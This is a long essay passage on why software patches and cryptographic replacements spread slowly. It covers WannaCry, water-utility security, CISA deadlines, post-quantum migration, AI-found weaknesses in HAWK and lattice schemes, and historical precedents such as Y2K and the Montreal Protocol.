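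The health service's technology body had also sent the trusts alerts in March and April telling them to install this patch. But the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. The technology body had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. An AI's warning would have reached the same overworked staff, but an AI that also counted the unpatched machines each morning might have got the attention of somebody senior.

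A British researcher stopped WannaCry mainly by luck. He noticed that the worm kept trying to reach an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that the worm shut itself down whenever that address answered. Many computers were still unpatched on June 27, when another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so a single forgotten computer could let it into a company that had patched nearly everything else. The White House later put NotPetya's total damage at about $10 billion.

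In August 2018, nearly 17 months after Microsoft released its fix, a variant of WannaCry shut down production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. Staff had connected a new tool without scanning it for viruses, and the worm spread to machines running unpatched Windows 7.

### Equipment that cannot stop

TSMC has excellent engineers and plenty of money, but its factories depend on operational technology, which is much harder to patch than office computers. Chip factories and water plants run day and night. A nuclear power station normally shuts down to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and its operators save as much maintenance as they can for those few weeks. A patch that needs a restart may have to wait until then.

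The owner often can't decide alone, either. Suppliers of control systems typically support only the software versions they have tested, so a plant that installs a Windows update before the supplier approves it may lose its support contract. In a hospital, the maker of a scanner has to confirm that a patch will not change the images or the radiation dose. An AI could run more of these tests in simulation, but somebody at the supplier still has to approve the result and take responsibility if a patient gets hurt.

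Medical and industrial equipment also often stays in use after support for its software ends. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while Microsoft supported Windows 7 for a little over ten. Once support ends, the supplier may never produce another patch, and the owner has to choose between replacing a machine that still works and leaving it vulnerable. In late 2022, Microsoft reported finding severe unpatched flaws in 75% of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks.

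Regulators allow for delays in installing patches. American rules for the high-voltage grid require operators to look for new patches at least every 35 days. An operator then has another 35 days either to install a patch or to write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way, and with such a plan it can comply for years without installing the patch.

Other protections can make that reasonable. The operator can put the controller on a separate network, block the traffic an exploit needs, or disconnect remote access until the next shutdown. These measures protect some old controllers better than a patch would. Those controllers obey any command that arrives over the network without checking who sent it, so an attacker who can reach one does not need a software flaw. A rushed programme to patch every controller in the country would not fix this, so an AI adviser might do better to recommend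 separating the networks first.

Qualys's figures show the same difficulty outside factories and hospitals. Among organisations that removed a serious flaw in Cisco's network equipment, the median time taken was 232 days. The median was 231 days for a flaw in F5's traffic-management devices and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. Qualys blames limited maintenance windows, the cost of downtime and updates that staff have to install by hand. Water plants also use this sort of equipment, and an intruder who controls the network can often get from there to the pumps.

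### Who gets protection last

About nine in ten of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. Many have no security specialist and rely on a contractor who visits occasionally. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic legal requirements for assessing risks and planning for emergencies. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

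Attackers linked to Iran exploited this in November 2023, when they took over a controller at one of the booster stations of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was reachable from the internet and had a simple default password. Staff switched to manual control, and the water remained safe. Someone with a checklist and a spare hour could have prevented the attack, though a patch would not have helped. Better advice would help a utility like this a lot, provided it comes with a person who can act on it.

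Measurements that pool many organisations tend to hide the worst-protected equipment. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) grouped flaws from the KEV catalogue by type of product. In nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines still had the flaw, with development tools the worst and virtualisation software next. These results seem to conflict with Qualys's 91%, probably mainly because Qualys's total consists largely of Windows computers, which get patched quickly, while Tenable's comparison gives a rarely patched product the same weight as a common one. The two companies also scan different customers.

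Differences between countries are harder to measure, because few studies compare patching speeds directly. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of security leaders and executives, 15% of those in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major attack on critical infrastructure. The share was 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. The same survey found that 35% of small organisations considered their own resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while large organisations had become more confident. These are opinions, and people who understand the risks well may be less confident yet run safer networks, but the gap between regions is large.

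Price probably explains some of it. BSA, a software trade group with an interest in high estimates, estimated that 15% of the software on American computers in 2017 was unlicensed, compared with 56% in India and 66% in China. People with unlicensed copies often switch off updates to avoid detection, and security experts thought this helped WannaCry spread in Russia and China.

Legitimate users can also have to pay for patches. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and charged organisations $61 per computer for another year of security updates, with the price doubling in each of the following two years. An office with 50 old computers would pay $21,350 over three years. A bank could easily afford this, but a rural clinic in a poor country might well go without the updates. This is one of the easier delays to remove, because a government or an AI company could pay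 for clinics' updates worldwide.

### Patches that install themselves

The surest way to speed up installation is to stop asking each owner to decide. Cyentia found that organisations removed flaws from Microsoft products about 15 times as fast as from products made by Oracle, HP or IBM, and attributed much of the difference to automatic tools and a fixed monthly schedule. In Qualys's data, the median time to fix flaws in office computers and the programs on them is consistently under 14 days.

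Two of the software flaws in that data are useful to compare because both affected ordinary office computers. One was Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, and Windows Update delivered the fix. The other was in WinRAR, a program for compressing files that has no automatic updater, so somebody had to notice the new version and install it.

| | Follina | WinRAR |
|---|---|---|
| How the fix arrived | Windows Update | New version installed separately |
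| Average time to close | 55 days | 137 days |
| Still open after a year | About 4% | About 15% |

Companies care more about Windows than about WinRAR, which would explain some of the difference. But both flaws were serious, and attackers had used both before disclosure. A vendor can build an updater once for all its customers, so adding one to the water plants' controllers might be worth more than any single patch, although a faulty automatic update can break many machines at once.

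Automatic updates also let a vendor protect users before disclosing a flaw. In January 2017 the makers of WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, fixed a flaw that let anyone alter a site's pages. They released the update without mentioning the flaw and waited six days for it to spread. They also privately asked companies that filter web traffic to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. Once they revealed the flaw, attackers defaced more than a million pages on sites whose owners had turned automatic updates off or whose updates had failed. This approach is becoming less reliable now that AI can find a flaw from its patch.

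With a cloud service, the customer doesn't have to install anything. In March 2021 Microsoft published patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server, which hackers were already exploiting. Organisations that ran their own servers had to install the patches quickly. Twenty days later Microsoft said that 92% of those servers had the patch or a temporary protection. That is fast, but by then intruders had left backdoors in tens of thousands of servers. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the cloud version, so its customers didn't have to do anything.

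Moving to the cloud makes many customers depend on one company's security. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including the State Department. The move is probably still a good one for a small town with no security staff of its own, but it covers only the town's email and billing. The controllers at its water plant have to stay next to the pumps and keep working when the internet connection fails, so someone will still have to patch them on site.

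### Deadlines

When nobody can install a patch centrally, a government can still set a deadline for installing it. In November 2021 CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws it lists, normally within two weeks for new ones. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

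The order seems to have worked fairly well. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning them from outside, reported in 2024 that organisations worldwide took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. That gap overstates the catalogue's effect, because organisations would have hurried to fix flaws under active attack anyway. Federal agencies provide better evidence. They were the only organisations bound by the order, and they were 56% more likely than others to meet CISA's deadlines, though they may also have had more staff. Across all organisations, about 60% of fixes came after the deadline.

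CISA (2026) replaced the order on June 10 with one that gives agencies less time to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them leave many others unfixed. According to Inside Privacy, CISA said it did this partly because AI is raising the number of known flaws and shortening the time before attackers use them. The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the machine is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit would give the attacker.

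Agencies must fix flaws with the worst combinations of risk factors within three days, and they must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Paubox reports that when CISA tried the rules on one large agency's flaws, 1% fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

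Three days is very short, given that Qualys's customers, who have scanners, still had more than two thirds of cases open after seven days. Beardsley wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage it, and he expects such deadlines to come up often, according to CyberScoop. Agencies have a better chance if only 1% of their flaws are that urgent, but that share depends on how many flaws attackers have exploited so far. If AI makes exploits easier to develop, CISA will add flaws to the catalogue faster, and some that agencies had put off until the next upgrade will be due in three days. The order would work better if CISA moved a flaw into the top group as soon as an AI had shown that the flaw could be exploited automatically, without waiting for the first victim.

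The government can also influence private companies by putting conditions on what it buys. FedRAMP (2026) has told cloud providers that serve federal agencies to adopt matching rules by December 7, 2026. Many of these providers also serve towns, hospitals and small firms. Where federal agencies and these customers share the same systems, the customers could get patches sooner too. But some providers run their government service on separate machines, and could meet the deadline there without patching other customers' systems any sooner.

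## Replacing cryptography and equipment already in use

CISA's three-day deadline makes sense only for flaws that a patch can fix. Suppose the AI finds a weakness in the mathematics behind the digital signatures the water plants rely on, rather than a bug in their code. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. Each controller checks the vendor's signature before installing an update, so anyone who could forge that signature could send malicious software to the pumps.

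Once they leave the factory, some devices can't change the code that checks signatures, as the US standards agency NIST warns in a report described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. A plant with controllers like that has to buy new ones, even if the vendor writes better signing code in a week.

### Why everyone has to move together

Two computers can encrypt a connection only with a method that both support. If a plant upgrades its controllers but its headquarters doesn't upgrade, connections between them keep using the old method. If a share p of all computers has upgraded and computers connect to each other at random, the new method protects p² of the connections. Upgrading half of the computers therefore protects 25% of connections, and protecting 99% requires upgrading 99.5% of computers. The first owner to upgrade gets no benefit from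 the expense until another owner upgrades too.

Signatures are even harder to replace than encryption. Two upgraded computers can encrypt their traffic safely right away, whatever others do. But a controller that accepts both old and new signatures will still accept a forged signature of the old kind, even if every honest sender has switched. It becomes safe only when its owner turns the old method off, but it then rejects honest senders who haven't upgraded, so each owner has a good reason to wait for the others.

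Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) lists software libraries, security hardware, digital certificates and communications protocols as things that have to change. An organisation often can't upgrade any of them until its vendors update their products. Many applications and devices also come with their own copy of the cryptography, and each copy needs a separate update. According to NIST, past transitions have taken 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full integration into working systems.

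AI already shortens the programming. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen and three doctoral students used it to implement three new cryptographic schemes in one or two weeks each. Saarinen (2026) estimates in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the work would have taken five times as long without AI. But saving a few weeks on the code makes little difference to a transition that takes ten years.

### SHA-1, from 2005 to 2030

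SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file that collide, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the malicious one. Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force should take about 2^80 attempts.

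In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding a SHA-1 collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash, in about 2^69 operations. That was roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 needed by brute force. It was still too many for anyone to produce a collision, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers intended. A replacement, SHA-2, had been a federal standard since 2002. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

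The companies that issue websites' certificates agreed to stop using SHA-1 from the start of 2016. Weeks after that date, the payment company Worldpay asked for an exception because more than 10,000 of its card terminals around the world could not handle the replacement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reluctantly agreed. Chrome and Firefox began to reject SHA-1 certificates in early 2017. On February 23, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first practical collision, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

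The web therefore took about 12 years to replace SHA-1, and finished at almost the moment the danger became real. Other systems have taken longer. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, almost 26 years after the first attack.

Defenders were lucky that the theoretical attack came so long before the practical one, but they were less lucky with MD5, an older hash function. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, yet Microsoft still used MD5 years later in a neglected part of its licensing system. The creators of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a collision there to pass off their software as a genuine Windows update.

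### IPv6, after 31 years

The internet's original address format, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which is fewer than one per person. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in December 1995. Google reports that roughly half of its users now connect over IPv6, up from less than 1% in mid-2012.

IPv6 adoption has been slow partly because early adopters gained little. A computer with only an IPv4 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv6 address. A website that adopted IPv6 in 2005 therefore had to keep running IPv4 too, yet it reached hardly any additional visitors. Network operators also put off the change by letting many devices share one IPv4 address.

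Companies building new networks had less reason to wait to adopt IPv6. India has one of the highest rates of IPv6 use in the world, largely because the phone company Reliance Jio built a new national network and opened it in 2016 with IPv6 already in place.

The move from IPv4 to IPv6 is a pessimistic precedent for a security measure, since nobody was going to attack a company for keeping IPv4. But a danger that exists only in an AI's forecast may not feel much more urgent to a plant manager than the shortage of addresses did.

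### The deadlines for post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most of the internet's connections and signatures. Nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such a machine. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, about eight years after it began the work, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures.

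In 2022 the Biden administration asked federal agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. An executive order of June 22, 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, set earlier dates for the most important systems. These were the main targets in early December 2026:

| Systems | Requirement or goal | Date |
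|---|---|---|
| New commercial equipment for US national security systems | Support post-quantum methods | From January 2027 |
| Large British organisations | Have a migration plan | 2028 |
| Google's own systems | Finish the move | 2029 |
| US national security equipment that can't run the new methods | Phase it out | 2030 |
| Other federal agencies' most important systems | Use post-quantum key agreement | December 31, 2030 |
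| The same federal systems | Use post-quantum signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Remaining federal systems, and large British organisations | Finish the move | 2035 |

The dates for national security equipment come from ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, and the British dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Google set its own target, and the British dates are guidance. Some of the table may soon be out of date. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST said on December 3 it would publish a faster timeline for retiring the old methods, but gave no new dates.

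Some of the harm from delay in replacing encryption can't be undone, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If an agency finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030 and its messages must stay secret for ten years, such a computer built before the end of 2040 would expose some of them. At a November briefing for congressional staff, Ari Schwartz, managing director of cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, said policymakers often pay for security only after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

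### How far the move has got

Cloudflare reports that post-quantum encryption now protects 73% of the human traffic through its network, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. In early 2024 the share was about 2%, though Cloudflare counted slightly differently then. That is very fast for cryptography, but the unprotected share has still taken about a year and a half to halve, compared with the 43 days assumed for the water plants' patch. At the same pace, coverage would reach 99% in about seven more years.

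The figure also covers only key agreement, and only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Websites still prove their identity almost entirely with the older signatures.

Government systems are much further behind. GAO checked whether 24 large federal agencies had listed the systems that use vulnerable cryptography, estimated the cost of replacing it, and tested post-quantum cryptography. No agency had fully done all three. Only one had a complete inventory of its priority systems, and none had tested post-quantum cryptography on its own network. The audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*, so it doesn't cover any progress since the June order.

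An AI could help with some of these reasons. Eighteen agencies told GAO that they lacked expertise in cryptography and in compiling such inventories. Nineteen did not use automated tools, and officials at 15 said that it was too early or that they were waiting for CISA to identify suitable ones. A capable AI with access to an agency's network could probably do much of the listing in days. One department has more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems alone, too many for people to check by hand. The old equipment would still have to be replaced. The government estimates that moving its priority systems will cost about $7.1 billion, a significant part of it for replacing machines that can't run the new methods.

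### Why browsers moved years ahead of embedded devices

The p² rule applies when thousands of owners decide separately, but on the web a few companies make most of the decisions. Google turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in Chrome in the spring of 2024, a few months before NIST finished the standard, and users didn't have to do anything. Cloudflare had already turned it on for the websites it serves. Once a network like Cloudflare has upgraded its end, every upgraded browser that connects to it is protected, so coverage rises with p instead of p². However, the new method makes the opening message of a connection longer, and some old firewalls and servers dropped connections when they received it.

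A controller in a water plant may have no automatic updates, a processor chosen 15 years ago for its low price, and a vendor that has to approve every change. Its connection may also be slow, which can be a problem because post-quantum signatures are large. In slides for NIST, Regenscheid (2026) lists a signature as 384 bytes with a common version of RSA and 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme. He expects the larger signatures to cause difficulties for satellite navigation and for radio messages between vehicles.

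Some smart-card and passport readers work at only 9,600 bits per second and accept at most 256 bytes at a time, according to *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (Mattsson and Lin, 2026). At that speed, an RSA signature takes about a third of a second to send, in two pieces, while a 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature takes two seconds, in ten pieces. A laptop sends the larger signature in an instant, but people would notice the delay at a passport gate.

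Owners can sometimes protect old equipment without replacing it. A plant can put a small modern computer in front of each old controller to encrypt everything that leaves the building. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action*, the Pentagon is looking for commercial software that can handle its encryption without hardware changes and be in use by the end of 2029. Encryption of this kind protects messages between sites, but it doesn't stop a controller from accepting a forged update that somebody brings in on a USB stick.

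### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for use on the constrained devices that ML-DSA suits badly. Its signatures were only 555 bytes, so the slow card reader could send one in under half a second. In May 2026, after two rounds of expert review, NIST advanced HAWK to a third round, which the agency expected to last about two years.

An Anthropic researcher then used Mythos Preview to look for an attack. The researcher was not an expert in the kind of mathematics HAWK uses and mostly gave the AI advice on managing the project. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that made its secret key easier to recover. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, and the researchers could run that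 attack from start to finish.

Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The versions meant for real use were still far too hard to break, but restoring the intended security would have required doubling the size of the keys, and HAWK's main attraction was being small. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) puts the time from publication to withdrawal at about 17 hours. Qtonic sells cryptographic inventories and has an interest in making the event sound dramatic, but it also points out that Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to consider it, and perhaps eight.

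That is still very quick, partly because anyone could run the attack and partly because ten designers could decide among themselves. No customer had to replace anything. If Mythos had found the same symmetry in 2036, with HAWK in millions of passports and pump controllers, the designers could have accepted the result just as fast, but replacing HAWK would have taken many years.

People had also been attacking HAWK without finding this. On June 25 four cryptographers published what they thought might be a much faster attack, which relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen used AI models to implement it in about two days, found that one of the assumptions failed in tests, and published his analysis on July 5. AI can evidently help refute mistaken warnings as well as produce correct ones.

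Results that can't be tested by running them take longer to check. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The attack needs far too many encrypted messages for anyone to carry it out, so researchers had to check the mathematics instead. Mythos took about a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

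### The November lattice results

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, even for a quantum computer. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method, but only for lattices much larger than those the standards use. At the sizes in use, the algorithm is slower than known attacks, which are also impractical.

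A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, formed the day before, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. On December 3 NIST said it remained confident in its standards. The response did not start from scratch, because outside cryptographers and the US government had received drafts and a computer had already checked the proofs.

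The public had no such preparation. Rumours that AI had broken something important spread for days before the release, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi complained that it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure people, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports. A water utility that had heard only the rumours might reasonably have paused its upgrade. The panel advised going ahead with upgrades, because breaking the older methods would take a far smaller quantum computer than this attack needs.

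The experts quickly agreed to carry on as planned. If they had decided that ML-KEM was unsafe, the organisations that switched to it first would have had to switch again. NIST chose a backup called HQC in 2025, but did not plan to finish that standard until 2027. Anthropic itself now has somewhat less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that ML-KEM uses, and somewhat more in a simpler kind that requires larger keys.

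This is a real argument against moving early, but engineers have a partial answer. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested another candidate, SIKE, on real web connections. Three years later researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single computer. The experiment had exposed nobody's messages, because the two companies had combined SIKE with a conventional method, and an attacker would have had to break both. NIST accepts such combinations as a temporary measure but warns that they add cost and complexity. Organisations can also build systems that let them swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding everything else, which engineers call crypto-agility. A water plant can ask for this in a new controller but can't easily add it to an old one.

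### Findings that officials have not published

Two days after the lattice papers, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that recent discoveries by AI companies affect the security of encryption that businesses and government agencies now use. Several unnamed companies had privately given the government the details, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but called for faster upgrades. Nine large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance within hours.

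Officials have not said which methods are affected or when the companies first told them, so outsiders can't measure how quickly the officials responded. They clearly took the findings seriously, but a utility can't test the warning as HAWK's designers could test theirs, because publishing the proof might help attackers. The utility has to trust the agencies, which are asking it to spend money on a danger they say is not immediate.

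The existing deadlines also look late given the pace of AI. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months here, as they do in hacking, criminals could have models that can rediscover the findings by mid-2027, three and a half years before federal agencies must finish the first part of the move. The lag may well be longer, since the companies probably used unreleased models. A theoretical weakness can also remain impractical to exploit for years, as SHA-1's did.

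Utilities can act on some of the advice at once. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told owners of national security systems to check, before they buy a device, that it verifies updates with quantum-resistant signatures, because the verification mechanism may be impossible to change later. The instruction doesn't bind a town's water plant, but the reasoning applies, since a controller bought in January 2027 could easily still be running the pumps in 2045.

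## When institutions have moved fast, and what haste has cost

American utilities have already met one hard deadline for repairing their computers. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Power companies, banks and governments spent the late 1990s fixing or replacing them, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Institutions have also moved unusually fast to repair the internet's naming system, protect the ozone layer, produce COVID-19 vaccines and get Ukraine's records out of reach of Russian missiles. These cases are famous partly because they went quickly, so they are better evidence of how fast institutions can move than of how fast they usually do.

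### A date that nobody could move

Programmers had known about the Year 2000 (Y2K) problem for decades, but Congress held its first hearing on it only in April 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* reports that cost estimates at that hearing were $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes a slow start followed by a rush. In May 1997, only 21% of the critical systems at 24 large agencies were ready. In February 1998, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work, and that October Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. About 92% of the systems were ready by the end of March 1999, and 99.9% were ready that December.

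These repairs sped up towards the end, whereas patching usually slows down. The share of systems still unrepaired halved about every 207 days up to March 1999, and about every 41 days after that. Agencies reported their own progress and decided which of their systems were critical, so the last few points may overstate how much was repaired.

Several measures helped. A House subcommittee graded each agency on a public report card, and agencies could rehire retired programmers without cutting their pay or pensions. Companies had been afraid of being sued if they made a mistake in telling one another which products would fail, until a law of October 1998 gave them limited protection. John Koskinen, who ran the president's council, wrote in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he was possibly the only person willing to take the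 job.

American companies and agencies paid for most of this themselves. Nextgov (1999) reported that the total was about $100 billion, or $365 per American, with a peak of $32 billion in 1998. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged that the threat had been real and the money well spent. But the committee was surprised that countries that started late also had few failures. It thought they had copied methods that the early starters had worked out, and many had turned back their computers' clocks as a temporary fix. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of the chips embedded in equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Some of the money spent checking pumps and lifts was therefore probably wasted, though nobody could have known that in 1997.

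The same government did much worse with a deadline it had set itself. In May 1998, a presidential directive gave the country five years to develop the ability to protect its critical infrastructure, including water supply, from attack. Twenty-five years later, the controller in Aliquippa still had its default password. The White House budget office told GAO that Y2K had been much simpler than security because Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. GAO noted in September 2000 that the focused leadership of the Y2K years had not continued.

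### The naming system, 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. An attacker could plant false answers in the servers that do this translation and send the bank's customers to a fake site. According to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a small group met at Microsoft on March 31 to discuss the flaw, a fix and a release date. Coordinators then contacted about 150 vendors in secret, and the patches came out together on July 8, 14 weeks after the meeting.

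The vendors could check the claim themselves. Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, points out that Kaminsky had to describe the flaw to companies such as Microsoft and Cisco because they would otherwise have had no reason to believe him. The fix also took little work and was already known. An attacker had to guess a number between 0 and 65,535 to fake an answer. Sending each query from a randomly chosen port made the guess about 16,000 times harder, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein had built this into his DNS software years earlier.

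Installing the patch took much longer than agreeing on it. Kaminsky had planned to keep the details secret for a month, but they leaked on July 21. Attack programs appeared two days later, and by July 30 there were confirmed victims. In one group of servers that Faber tracked, the vulnerable share fell from 62% to 25% in a month and then stopped falling. In Austria, Lendl (2008) found in *Patching Nameservers* that 62% of busy servers were still unpatched after 19 days. Those servers handled only 42% of the queries because larger operators had patched sooner. Large companies elsewhere were also quick. Kaminsky said in August that 70% of the Fortune 500 had patched their mail servers (Jackson 2008, *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*).

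About a quarter of DNS servers were still unprotected against the Kaminsky flaw in November (Prince, 2008, *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds*). In a separate survey, the most common reason given for not patching was a lack of staff, and 30% of respondents had not heard of the flaw despite months of press coverage.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted, and for a decade governments did little beyond banning CFCs in some aerosols, which cheap pump sprays could replace. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989.

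They could act that quickly partly because the preparations were complete. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries had adopted the Vienna Convention two months before the scientists published. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it authorized the UN's environment programme to start negotiating them.

The industry was also small. DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, DuPont came to support international limits in 1986 because it expected strict American rules anyway, and because the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. European producers suspected that DuPont wanted the limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough. A leading AI company that asks for limits on training can expect rivals to be just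 as suspicious.

Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although people often credit its success to their being so. Chemists had known the molecules for decades but had not worked out how toxic they were or how to use them in existing equipment. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted patents that mentioned 14 candidate chemicals. The number was flat until 1987 and then rose by about 400% relative to comparable industrial chemicals, or by 135% on a more conservative method. DuPont says it spent $500 million developing substitutes, according to MIT Technology Review. The treaty gave companies a reason to do this work, and it started with a target they thought they could meet, a 50% cut by 1998. In 1990, governments changed the target to a full phase-out and agreed to help developing countries pay for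 it. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty made it expensive to stay out. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade, and UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* dates the worldwide phase-out to 2010.

The negotiators kept the treaty simple by exempting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they thought only 0.5% escaped. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6% now escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by some seven years. The world can probably tolerate that delay, because ozone loss builds up over decades. But the 13 years between the warning and the treaty would have been too long if the damage had spread as fast as a computer worm.

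### Vaccines in under a year

Vaccines typically take about ten years or longer to develop. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, began on May 15, 2020, and the first people outside trials received a dose 213 days later.

Researchers had done much of the scientific work before the programme began. They had spent years developing mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, and after the SARS and MERS outbreaks they had learned which coronavirus protein to target. When the new virus's genetic sequence appeared in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days. Testing and approval took the next 11 months, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days.

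Government money shortened the rest of vaccine development. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies ran trial phases at the same time and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked, in some cases because the government had taken on the financial risk. They still ran trials with tens of thousands of people and followed participants for about two months after the second dose.

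Operation Warp Speed needed few people to agree, because two US departments ran it with six companies and one regulator authorised the vaccines. Production was harder to speed up. The goal was 300 million doses, but companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had taken a week to arrive before the pandemic. It then took even longer for people to accept the vaccines.

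### Ukraine's records

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country, where missiles could destroy them. It was clear by January that Russia planned to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Parliament changed the law about a week before the invasion.

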